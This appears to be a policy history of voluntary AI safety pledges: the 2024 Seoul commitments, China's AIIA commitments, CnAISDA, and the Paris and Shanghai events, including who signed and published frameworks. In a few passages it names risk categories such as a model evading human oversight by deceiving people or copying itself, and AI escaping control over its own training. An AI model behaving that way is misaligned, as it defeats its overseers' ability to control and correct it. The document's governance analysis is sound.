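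The text groups the companies' duties under three outcomes, and most of it is about the first, managing risk. A company assesses a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explains with examples how it chose them. It monitors how close its models come to those thresholds, and decides in advance how it will reduce risks and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway.

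The second outcome is accountability, under which a company assigns named roles and enough resources to this work. The third is transparency, under which a company tells the public how it is carrying out the commitments and explains what part, if any, governments, academics and other outsiders play in checking. It can leave out details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society.

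The strongest promise comes under the first outcome. If a company cannot keep a model's risks below its thresholds, then "in the extreme" it will not develop or deploy the model at all. This could mean abandoning a product after spending a great deal on it. But the company also chooses the thresholds and decides whether its safeguards are good enough, so it could set the thresholds high enough to keep the promise without ever stopping a model. The text calls for input from "trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate", but gives none of them a veto.

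The commitments cover only frontier AI, and some signatories, such as Samsung and IBM, may have had no model of that kind.

In one paragraph of the text, the companies affirm a list of current best practices taken from the White House promises of July 2023. The list contains all eight promises in their original order. Nine of the sixteen companies had already signed them.

According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), an academic history of British AI policy, the commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Those three companies could meet the main new duty with their existing documents, so the other thirteen signatories had more to do.

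### How the hosts announced it

The British government wrote that the two hosts had "secured" the pledge. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong Ho, claimed less credit for the hosts. He "warmly" welcomed the commitments and said he expected the companies to carry them out. *Global tech giants pledge safety commitments at AI summit in Seoul*, an article on the Korean news portal Daum, repeated the British claim but named Korea first, reporting that "Korea and Britain secured commitments". It cited the British government's statement as its source.

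The headline of the British release lists North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East. The first signatories named in the release are Zhipu.ai, from China, and the Technology Innovation Institute, from the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The full list comes later and begins with Amazon. A summary at the top also singles out companies "from China and the UAE" for the promise not to develop or deploy models that are too dangerous.

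The most likely reason is that these companies were the newsworthy part of the announcement. American firms had been making safety promises to the White House for almost a year. Of the seven Seoul signatories that had not made those promises, six came from outside the United States: Zhipu, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 (both from the UAE), Mistral AI, Naver and Samsung. Sunak's claim that it was a "world first" for companies from so many parts of the globe to agree to the same commitments depended on those six.

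Zhipu was the most important signatory, because it allowed the UK government to write of "representation from the US and China, the world's two biggest AI powers". One start-up is rather limited representation for China, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek signed. The release quotes supportive statements from four people at Chinese organisations, but none from a Chinese official. It also quotes a supporter for thirteen of the sixteen signatories, but not for either of the Korean companies.

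Nine of the sixteen companies were American. At Bletchley, governments had recognised that they had a role in ensuring that outside evaluators test frontier models "developed within their countries", in the words of the UK government's statement on the testing session. By that division, the US government was responsible for more than half of the companies on the Seoul list, and the two host governments for three at most.

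The hosts brought the companies together, gave them an occasion to sign and set a date for the main promise. The British government had few other ways to get American companies to publish frameworks. But it also used the pledge to answer a question about its own plans. Computer Weekly asked the technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments and whether voluntary ones were enough. A spokesperson gave no date for a law, replying that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and were evidence of British leadership in the international conversation.

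### South Korea's own pledge

On the second day of the summit, the South Korean government hosted an AI Global Forum alongside the ministers' meeting, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. Prime Minister Han Duck-soo opened it, and fourteen companies signed a separate text there, the Seoul AI Business Pledge. Six were Korean: Kakao, KT, LG AI Research, Naver, Samsung Electronics and SK Telecom. The others were Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Cisco joined in August 2024, according to the copy of the *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) in "The World and Japan" Database, an academic archive in Tokyo.

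The Asia Business Daily's *"Commitment to Responsible AI Development"* reported that Lee announced the pledge together with company representatives. The day before, Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, had addressed the summit by video, and Daum's *Global leaders vow to promote safe, inclusive AI at Seoul summit* (2024) noted that the heads of Samsung and Naver had pledged to make AI innovation safer.

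The Business Pledge follows the summit's three themes: safety, innovation and inclusivity. On safety, the companies commit to policies for finding and managing risks and to responding to incidents. On innovation, they promise to keep investing in state-of-the-art models, to work with start-ups and smaller firms, and to help train professionals. On inclusivity, they promise services for socially vulnerable people and new opportunities for developing countries.

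Companies like Google and Microsoft would have kept investing in advanced AI without promising to. The companies also say they support governments' efforts to widen access to computing resources, which several of them stood to profit from.

The pledge has no deadline or risk thresholds and does not require companies to publish anything. The minister made at least one part of it sound firmer than it is. According to The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024), he said the companies had agreed to implement measures to identify AI-generated content with watermarks. The pledge commits them only to "work towards the development of methodologies where appropriate, such as watermarking".

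The Business Pledge gave South Korea a list that included six of its own companies alongside some of the best-known American ones. Eight companies, including Naver and Samsung, signed both Seoul pledges. The other four Korean companies, Kakao, KT, LG AI Research and SK Telecom, signed only the Business Pledge, so they had made no promise about severe risks or about stopping a dangerous model.

### The thresholds that governments were going to set

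Governments also made promises to one another in Seoul. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024), leaders commend the creation of AI safety institutes and state a "shared ambition" to develop an international network. Their next steps "may include" sharing information about models and their risks.

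The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for frontier AI. Donelan said in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would work together on where risks become severe. A public standard from governments could have made the company pledge much stronger, because anyone could have seen whether a company had set its own thresholds too high.

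The ministers described two severe risks. A model might meaningfully help non-state groups develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself. The ministers did not specify how much help is "meaningful" or how to measure it. The press release first describes countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", but its next paragraph says only that they "set the ambition of developing proposals" for discussion before the Paris summit.

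The thresholds did not appear at the Paris summit. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* complained that the summit was supposed to build on the Seoul promises but "ignored them entirely". CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* found that leaders there preferred to talk about action and faster progress.

Governments still do not seem to have agreed on shared thresholds, and even the newer rules leave the choice to companies. The EU's code of practice asks developers to define their own measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use.

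China signed none of these texts, although it attended the summit in person and joined the ministers' discussion of safety. It had signed at Bletchley and would sign again in Paris, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes. The British government said only that it looked forward to further engagement and did not explain China's absence from the list. That absence made Zhipu's signature more useful to the hosts. The UAE, by contrast, signed the ministers' statement and had two organisations on the company list.

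### Who published a framework

On 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, the British government added four companies to its list of signatories: Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. The list now had twenty signatories, three of them Chinese. MLex (2025) pointed out that the additions greatly increased the Chinese presence just before the Paris summit.

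The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, made the earliest count after the deadline, grading the sixteen original signatories on every component of the pledge. Ten had failed to fulfil all of it in public, according to the group's press release, Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Six companies received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, summarised the same tracker in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) as showing that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. "Fully met" is generous, given that top grade and the Midas Project's finding that the thresholds were vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

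METR, a research group that tests AI models and introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, counts the documents without grading them. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by March 2025, and the December edition still lists twelve. Ten were original signatories, and two, Magic and Nvidia, joined later. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories without a framework and treats IBM and Samsung separately. IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices. A lenient count that included both would be fourteen of the twenty signatories.

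The table below sorts the signatories by home country and uses METR's stricter count.

| Home country | Signed in May 2024 | Joined in February 2025 | No framework for severe risks, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia | IBM, Inflection AI |
| Canada | Cohere | | |
| France | Mistral AI | | Mistral AI |
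| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | | Samsung Electronics |
| UAE | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | | Technology Innovation Institute |
| China | Zhipu.ai | 01.AI, MiniMax | Zhipu.ai, 01.AI, MiniMax |

Nine of the eleven American companies had published a framework, but only three of the nine companies from elsewhere had, although the hosts had presented the pledge's geographical spread as its great achievement. Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute, the two signatories that the British release named first, still had not produced one ten months after the deadline.

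The most recent evidence covers fewer companies. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from an American nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, assessed nine developers on public documents and survey answers up to 3 June 2026. Seven of them had signed at Seoul. Of these, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, while Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had not. METR's list from December 2025 is the best guide to the other thirteen signatories. If none of them has published a framework since, the total in late 2026 is still twelve out of twenty.

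The index also gives a rough idea of how much a signature reveals about a company. Its seven expert panelists graded each company's safety framework, or what served as one. Z.ai received a D-, the same as Alibaba Cloud, and Mistral received an F, the same as DeepSeek. Neither Alibaba Cloud nor DeepSeek had signed, so in these cases a foreign government would have learned very little from the list of signatories.

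### What the frameworks contain

Some published frameworks leave out what the company promised in Seoul. In its December 2025 study, METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine common elements, three of which are central to the Seoul text. Nine frameworks had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six companies, fewer than a third of the twenty signatories, had all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

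Cohere's framework had none of the three. It concentrates on problems such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. Hersey (2025) reported in *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears* that Sara Hooker, then a vice president at Cohere, defended this kind of focus in Paris, contrasting the company's emphasis on privacy and security with other developers' interest in "more sci fi, long-term risks". These are sensible priorities for a company that sells AI to businesses. But Cohere had signed a pledge about severe risks, and a reader who saw only that it had published a framework would assume the framework covered them.

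At the same event, Lisa Soder, a researcher at the policy organisation Interface, criticised the new frameworks for using hedged phrases like "we may decide" and "we aim to" in passages about telling governments of a danger to the public. She wanted governments to put the commitments into law.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which have the most complete frameworks, have since weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a red line, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach, but its promise not to develop or deploy a model has no exception for a company whose rivals carry on.

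A company could reply that the text lets it consider "other relevant risk factors" when it sets a threshold, and that releasing a dangerous model might add little risk if a rival has already released an equally dangerous one. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a single company. But if every company relied on it, the pledge, which the hosts had announced as a promise to stop, would not stop any of them once the first dangerous model was out.

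### Where law has taken over

Several governments have since made parts of the pledge compulsory. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). New York passed a similar law in December 2025. Five leading companies have published fuller frameworks, which the Future of Life Institute links to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU. For a large American developer, the Seoul promise to publish now matters less than California's legal requirement.

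Mistral has not published the framework it promised in Seoul, but it has signed the EU's code of practice, which commits developers of the most powerful models to write one before they put such a model on the market. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act's binding duties.

A Chinese company without a framework may still have its models checked. Under rules from 2023, providers of public-facing generative AI that could influence public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release, according to Zhang and colleagues. These assessments deal mainly with content and security, and much less with the catastrophic risks the Seoul text addressed. Chinese companies have also made promises at home that resemble the Seoul text, beginning with a pledge seventeen of them signed in December 2024.

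## China's industry commitments and the Paris summit of 2025

Most of China's large AI developers did not join the Seoul commitments. Seven months later, in December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The following February, a speaker from the state research academy that had drafted the pledge mentioned it to an international audience on the sidelines of the AI Action Summit in Paris, and credited it to industry.

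### Who wrote the commitments and who signed them

The pledge came out of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an intermediary between the Chinese government and companies. Luong and Arnold (2021) report in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* that a group of institutions founded it in October 2017 under the leadership of the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the ministries for science and industry. Of the 567 members they identified from a 2020 list, 511 were companies, but government bodies and state-owned firms made up nearly half of the vice-chairs. The alliance also helps the state pick promising companies. The winner of its 2018 medical AI competition received cash, research subsidies and investment from a state-backed fund, worth about $4 million in all.

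The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which is under the industry ministry, runs the alliance's secretariat. CAICT's president is also the alliance's secretary-general, according to a CAICT notice on the Chinese security news site Secrss (2025). CAICT writes in its report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), that it researched, drafted and issued the commitments through the alliance. It is therefore much clearer who wrote these commitments than who wrote the White House or Seoul pledges, although what the companies asked CAICT to change remains unknown.

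It is also unclear whether the ministry approved the text. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, describes the government's backing as implicit and argues that it gives the promises extra weight. His best evidence is a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline in the AI industry, which the alliance released in May 2019 and New America translated into English (*Translation*, 2019). According to Singer, that pledge and related recommendations from the alliance's working groups became the foundation for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs an AIIA pledge may therefore be getting an early look at its future legal duties.

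AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) contains the full text and the list of signatories, with DeepSeek's name translated literally as "DeepQuest". The technology giants on the list are Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance's cloud arm. Four start-ups that build large language models signed: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Ant Group, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, the security firm 360, China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom also signed. Moonshot, whose reasoning model Singer ranks with DeepSeek's as a competitor to OpenAI's o1, was not among them. The number of signatories had grown to 22 by January 2026, according to CAICT.

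### The six promises

Under the first commitment, which covers organisation, a company names a leader responsible for safety, sets up specialised teams and manages risks from development through to deployment. It also defines "realistic safety risk baselines" and takes "appropriate" measures when it releases an open-source model, which outsiders can download and adapt.

Under the second commitment, experts red-team models before each release or update. For large models, they concentrate on general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on fields such as healthcare, finance and law. Under the third, companies promise to detect data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupted material in a model's training data, and to encrypt business data and control access to it. The fourth covers the hardware and software that AI systems run on, and includes regular penetration tests (simulated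 break-ins) and an incident response plan.

The fifth commitment, on transparency, is to disclose safety measures and tell the public about models' capabilities, limitations and risks. The sixth is to research newer dangers, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. Companies also promise to share the findings and to build AI that helps with society's most pressing challenges.

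### How they compare with the Seoul text

Singer finds that the two texts sometimes use identical language and concludes that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese commitments. He reports that the people behind the Seoul text had approached Chinese companies before that summit, so some of the December signatories had probably known the text for months. Both pledges include red-teaming, disclosing a model's capabilities and limits, naming who is responsible within the company, and researching risks.

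Apart from named responsibility, most of this overlap is with the paragraph of the Seoul text that came from the White House promises of July 2023. For instance, the Chinese line about pressing challenges closely resembles the last of the eight White House promises. So an academy under a Chinese ministry was asking Alibaba and Huawei for several of the things the Biden administration had asked of Google and Microsoft. However, the main duties Seoul had added to the American list are weaker or missing in the Chinese commitments.

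| Subject | Chinese commitments, December 2024 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | AI models in general, with extra testing for large ones | Frontier models |
| Limits on risk | "Realistic" baselines that each company defines | Thresholds for severe risks, with an explanation of how the company chose them |
| If a model exceeds the limit | No provision | "In the extreme", no development or deployment |
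| What companies publish | Safety measures, capabilities, limits and potential risks | The same kinds of information, plus a safety framework for severe risks |
| Deadline | None | The Paris summit, for the framework |
| Open-source releases | "Appropriate safety measures" | No specific provision |
| Security | Training data, user data and infrastructure | Mainly cybersecurity and unreleased model weights |

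The "baselines" are the closest equivalent to Seoul's thresholds. A strict company could treat a baseline as a point at which it stops, but a baseline for rude or inaccurate answers would also meet the commitment. Companies setting a baseline do not have to consider biological weapons, large-scale hacking or a model that evades human control, and they do not have to say what they will do if a model falls short.

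Singer's economic explanation is that the Chinese government wanted to show that it embraced AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies had done lasting damage, and that red lines might have looked too restrictive. This fits the government's decision in July 2023 to soften its draft rules on generative AI so that they gave development and safety equal emphasis.

The Chinese text is stronger on data poisoning, infrastructure security and open source, which the Seoul text covers briefly or not at all. Data poisoning and weak infrastructure are ordinary problems for a bank or hospital that uses AI, and open source is important because several Chinese developers give their models away. The Chinese text does not include a promise to label AI-generated content, but Chinese law already required that.

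Chinese law had also gone further than either pledge on access before release. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), an annual review by a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, reports that developers of public chatbots and image generators must register them and give regulators access to a model before it is deployed. Both provincial and national authorities must approve. By the end of 2024, 302 systems had been registered. The British government had no such power when it was waiting for companies to give it access to their models after Bletchley. But the Chinese tests deal mainly with political content, discrimination and other domestic concerns, so a foreign government would learn little from them about the severe risks in the Seoul text.

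The pledge sets no deadline for companies to carry it out, as Concordia AI points out, and it names nobody to check compliance. The companies accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", which could mean anyone. In July 2025, eighteen companies did publish accounts of what they had done.

### A network instead of an institute

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which hosted the Paris event, was new. Shortly before the summit, Stanford University's DigiChina project examined its website, which was only in English and had many broken links. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reported that the organisation claimed to represent China in dealings with AI safety institutes abroad. Its Chinese name puts development before safety and uses the word "network", which is a more accurate description.

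*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to explain the institute's origins. It credits a small group of experts who are well connected to the government and to foreign scientists. The best known are Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science; Xue Lan, a policy scholar who advises China's cabinet; and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. All three are at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

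Britain and the United States had announced their AI safety institutes at Bletchley in November 2023, which gave the Chinese group a model. In June 2024, several Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference welcomed the idea of a national institute. A month later the Communist Party's Third Plenum, which sets economic and social policy for the next five years, called for a system to supervise AI safety. Rival groups then seem to have competed to become the national institute. Beijing and Shanghai each set up a local body, and websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute appeared.

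The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten founding members. China was not a member, though individual Chinese experts joined some sessions. DigiChina's researchers could not establish whether the organisers had excluded China or whether it had been too slow to create an institute.

Eight existing institutions make up CnAISDA:

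- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development, which, like CAICT, belongs to the industry ministry

CAICT was thus involved in both the company pledge and the body that would represent China abroad. The list does not include the new local institutes in Beijing and Shanghai. Tsinghua provides the network's address and telephone number.

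The network's founders say that the state supports them, which is probably true, but nobody has explained what the support consists of. Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance at the Paris AI Summit* (2025) reports Fu as saying that China had set up the network "with government support" and that it was equivalent to other countries' institutes. DigiChina found no clear sign that it was a government office, and MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* (2025) called it "semi-governmental". *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that an official of the state planning commission later publicly confirmed the government's backing. Singer and colleagues had already suspected that the commission, which also helped to found the AIIA, was the network's sponsor.

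When someone in Paris asked Fu why China had no institute of its own, she answered that many government departments, research bodies and companies already worked on AI safety, and that a network let all of them take part and share what they knew. Singer and colleagues add a political reason. With a network, the government did not have to choose among institutions that all wanted the job, and it could decide later who would regulate frontier AI. Canada and France had also spread the work over several existing bodies.

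Geopolitechs, a technology policy newsletter whose author attended several events in Paris, offers a less flattering explanation. The author suspects that no Chinese institution leads on AI safety and that the government either had not decided what it wanted or preferred to leave things as they were. This is compatible with the Carnegie account, since an undecided government has good reason to avoid favoring one institution.

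CnAISDA's form as a network limited its resources and authority. Singer and colleagues found no separate staff, research team or budget there, whereas Britain's institute began with about £50 million a year and had more than 100 staff. Several of CnAISDA's members test models, but the network itself does not, and it has no authority to demand access to them.

### What China brought to Paris

Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing led China's delegation to Paris as President Xi Jinping's special representative. He was more senior than the head of the delegation to Bletchley, a vice minister of science. Zhang is responsible for industry, information technology and workplace safety, and he had spent much of the previous year urging Chinese manufacturers to adopt AI. According to the foreign ministry's account in Geopolitechs' *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit* (2025),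 China wanted closer cooperation, progress on a United Nations digital agreement, and guests for that summer's AI conference in Shanghai.

Zhang spoke on 10 February. According to Xinhua's official report, *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), he presented Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 as China's solution for governing AI. He called for AI that does good, cooperation on innovation and widely shared benefits. The report does not mention the AIIA commitments or CnAISDA. It is a summary, so Zhang may have referred to either in passing, but neither was part of the message the government chose to publicise.

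CnAISDA held its event the next day. It was "official" in that the summit listed it as a side event. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute organised it with Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue heads. According to the Tsinghua institute's account, *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), more than 150 people registered and over 140,000 watched online. Xue chaired the meeting and introduced the network as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. The foreign speakers included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute.

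Wei Liang, a vice president of CAICT, mentioned the company commitments in a speech. He first listed government plans and standards, beginning with the national AI development plan of 2017. He then said that industry had responded "proactively" and taken the initiative on safety, and gave three examples: the commitments, a report on AI risk governance and a safety benchmark for large models. All three came at least partly from his own academy, which belongs to a ministry. CAICT had drafted the commitments and written the report, and it had launched the benchmark with the AIIA.

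This is the only known presentation of the commitments at the Paris summit. Wei did not speak as a member of the government delegation, and there is no sign that the government submitted the commitments to the summit or asked other governments to welcome them. Britain and South Korea had put their names at the top of the Seoul list, but the Chinese state was involved in Paris at most indirectly, through an academy under a ministry. The academy cited a pledge it had written, at an event held by a network it belonged to, and credited the pledge to companies.

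Other promises by Chinese companies reached Paris through foreign governments. MiniMax and 01.AI had just joined the Seoul list, and Baidu and Lenovo became founding members of a French alliance on environmentally sustainable AI. In January, Singer had hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul text in Paris, bringing the two pledges together, but Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent did not sign.

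### The six-point initiative and the summit statement

CnAISDA's main offering at its event was an initiative on international cooperation, which Singer and colleagues reproduce in English and Chinese. Its six points call for:

- a global framework with the United Nations at the centre and an active role for AI safety institutes
- joint action against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists and organised crime
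- scientific agreement on risks and red lines
- more sharing of information among researchers, companies and governments
- international research networks and expert panels on safety
- help for developing countries to govern AI

The initiative's third point goes much further than the company pledge. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity, whereas CAICT had left thresholds for severe risks out of the Chinese companies' commitments two months earlier. The Chinese version is softer, calling for early warning about such systems without mentioning thresholds, though both versions mention red lines. The initiative assigns the work to scientists and governments in general and gives no Chinese company or agency a specific task.

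The Chinese government signed the summit's Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. According to CSIS, 61 countries and regional blocs signed it. *AI Action Summit* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) reported that the United States and the United Kingdom did not. China had been absent from the government texts in Seoul, but in Paris it again endorsed a summit's outcome. The statement is a political commitment, like the Bletchley Declaration, and signing it did not make China answerable to other states for the promises of Alibaba or DeepSeek.

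### Why the government backed the network

Singer and colleagues think the Chinese government supported CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. Most of what is known about the network fits this view. It launched abroad, had a website that ordinary Chinese readers could not use, and described its job as representing China to foreign institutes. The launch also came less than three months after the San Francisco meeting, which China could not join as a member.

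The company pledge also seems to address an international audience. Its English preamble describes self-discipline as key to "earning the trust of the global community". When CAICT reissued the text under CnAISDA's name in July 2025, the English version again referred to international trust, while the Chinese version mentioned only the trust of society.

The network's founders could want to take part and also be concerned about safety, and their concern is hard to doubt. Yao told an audience in Shanghai in 2024 that AI would eliminate humanity if people did nothing. Xue co-wrote an article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control. Both gave these warnings before the network existed, and Yao gave his in China as well as abroad. Singer and colleagues accept that the founders' concern is authentic, but distinguish it from the party leadership's motives.

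China's leaders have also spoken about the dangers of AI. At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared safety measures to the brakes on a car. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top policymaking body, held a study session on AI. Its official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, warning and emergency response. These are signs of concern, but the government had not given CnAISDA any of the work the summary described. The company commitments show a similar gap between concern and action. In September 2024 Yao and other scientists called for safety frameworks for frontier AI in a joint statement from Venice, but the AIIA commitments that followed in December did not require them.

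Others see CnAISDA as little more than display. Geopolitechs calls it a loose network, "not even a concrete organization", and questions whether a list of famous institutions will achieve anything without an agenda, authority or money. Eight months after the launch, Elmgren and colleagues found no dedicated staff or budget and little substantive action on global-scale risks. This is strong evidence against treating CnAISDA as the equal of the British institute, despite what its founders said in Paris.

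The company commitments are harder to explain as display. A CAICT vice president mentioned them briefly, but a government that wanted to show them off could have put them in the vice-premier's speech or invited the companies to sign again in front of foreign ministers. Their most detailed follow-up, the disclosures of July 2025, took place in China. The alliance's record suggests a more practical domestic purpose, since its earlier self-discipline pledge had prepared the ground for regulation. If the new pledge does the same, Chinese companies may eventually face binding rules on some of these promises, but the 2024 text contains no threshold for severe risks that regulators could use as a starting point.

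## The World AI Conference in Shanghai, 2025 and 2026

The Chinese government hosted the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, whereas in Paris China's safety network had a side event at a summit run by France. As host, the government set the agenda, chose the opening ceremony speakers and decided which documents to put in front of foreign delegations. If it wanted other governments to see Chinese companies' promises as a national achievement, the conference was the easiest place to present them that way.

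According to Elmgren and colleagues, the conference had been almost exclusively domestic until that summer, when more foreign visitors came. More than thirty other countries and international organisations took part in a separate ministerial meeting.

A document's place on the programme shows how much the host wants people to notice it. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) puts the opening ceremony and main forum at the top, followed by two plenary sessions and more than 100 smaller forums. In 2025 China's safety network, CnAISDA, organised the first plenary on safety. The state broadcaster CGTN also streamed a CnAISDA forum on AI development and security live for English speakers (*Live*, 2025). The company pledge appeared at the plenary, one level below the event where Premier Li Qiang spoke.

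### The same promises with "China" in the title

On 26 July, Yu Xiaohui released the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework. Yu heads CAICT, the state academy that drafted the December 2024 pledge for the AIIA industry alliance. Representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another institute under the industry ministry joined him on stage.

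The Framework revises the December pledge, whose title had not mentioned any country. Its preamble attributes the promises to the members of CnAISDA, all of which are universities, laboratories and institutes.

In its announcement, CAICT wrote that China's work promoting voluntary safety commitments by leading firms had won high praise from foreign colleagues at the conference, whom it did not name. It also promised to contribute "Chinese wisdom and Chinese strength" to global AI safety governance. No other known statement by a Chinese state body comes as close to presenting the company pledge as a national contribution.

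In Concordia AI's account, the government officials at the plenary were less interested in the pledge. Huo Fupeng, the state planning commission official who confirmed the government's support for CnAISDA, instead cited the Shanghai AI Laboratory's "45-degree law" as an example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety. Under this law, safety should improve in proportion to capability.

The first five promises stayed the same. In the sixth, on safety research, CAICT removed the references to bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. It instead asked companies to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", and to prevent abuse in "high-risk scenarios".

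The Framework does not name these fields or scenarios. Yu could easily have named some, since at the same plenary he warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Removing the words about uncontrollable systems was also odd, because in the conference's main forum Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed China's Politburo on AI in April, warned that AI in charge of its own training could escape human control.

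In the seventh promise, which is new, companies agree to join international discussions of AI safety and to share experience and good practice in identifying, assessing and controlling risks. They also agree to provide public education and skills training to help bridge the "global intelligence divide" (the Chinese text leaves out "global"). A company could keep most of this promise by sending a speaker to conferences and running some training courses. It would not have to answer a foreign government's questions or let a foreign safety institute test a model.

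### Whether companies signed the new version

In October 2025 Elmgren and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek and other important companies were "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". A reader commenting on their article called this claim "highly misleading". The reader said that the second round was only the AIIA's follow-up work plan, and that companies had not signed it because it described future tasks. The reader added that DeepSeek and others had just reported on how they had carried out the first round.

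CAICT's documents settle most of this dispute. Its announcement names the four institutions that released the Framework and lists no company signatories. In its January 2026 report, CAICT counts 22 signatories to the December 2024 pledge but says only that it led the Framework's release. DeepSeek's name is missing from the Framework because no company's name is on it. Elmgren and colleagues were right that DeepSeek had not signed, but their wording suggests that other companies had, and there is no evidence of that.

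Concordia AI's account of the updated commitments lists an "increased number of signatories" among the main changes and names five newcomers: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. But these five almost certainly signed the original text. Their names appeared on a website about carrying out its six promises, and adding them to the first seventeen signatories gives exactly the 22 that CAICT counts for the December pledge.

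The commenter was right that companies had not signed, but "work plan" describes the Framework poorly because it contains seven general promises and no tasks or dates. The nearest thing to a plan is a sentence in CAICT's announcement about working with "signatory companies" to put the Framework into practice through disclosure and testing. CAICT presumably meant the companies that signed in December, which had agreed to six promises but not the seventh.

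No company is known to have signed the additions on misuse or international cooperation, which were the parts most relevant to foreign governments. This matters more to those governments than who was absent.

### What the companies disclosed

Eighteen companies reported in July 2025 on how they were carrying out the December pledge. CAICT had begun collecting the material in March and published it on the website it launched with the AIIA. The 43 entries cover all six promises and describe, among other things, how companies organise safety teams, set risk baselines, run adversarial tests and respond to emergencies.

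CAICT's report does not name the eighteen companies, but the commenter who disputed the October article identified DeepSeek as one of them. If all eighteen had signed the pledge, at least thirteen of the original seventeen signatories must have reported. That is a better turnout than the Seoul commitments had, but the task was much easier because companies did not have to write a safety framework.

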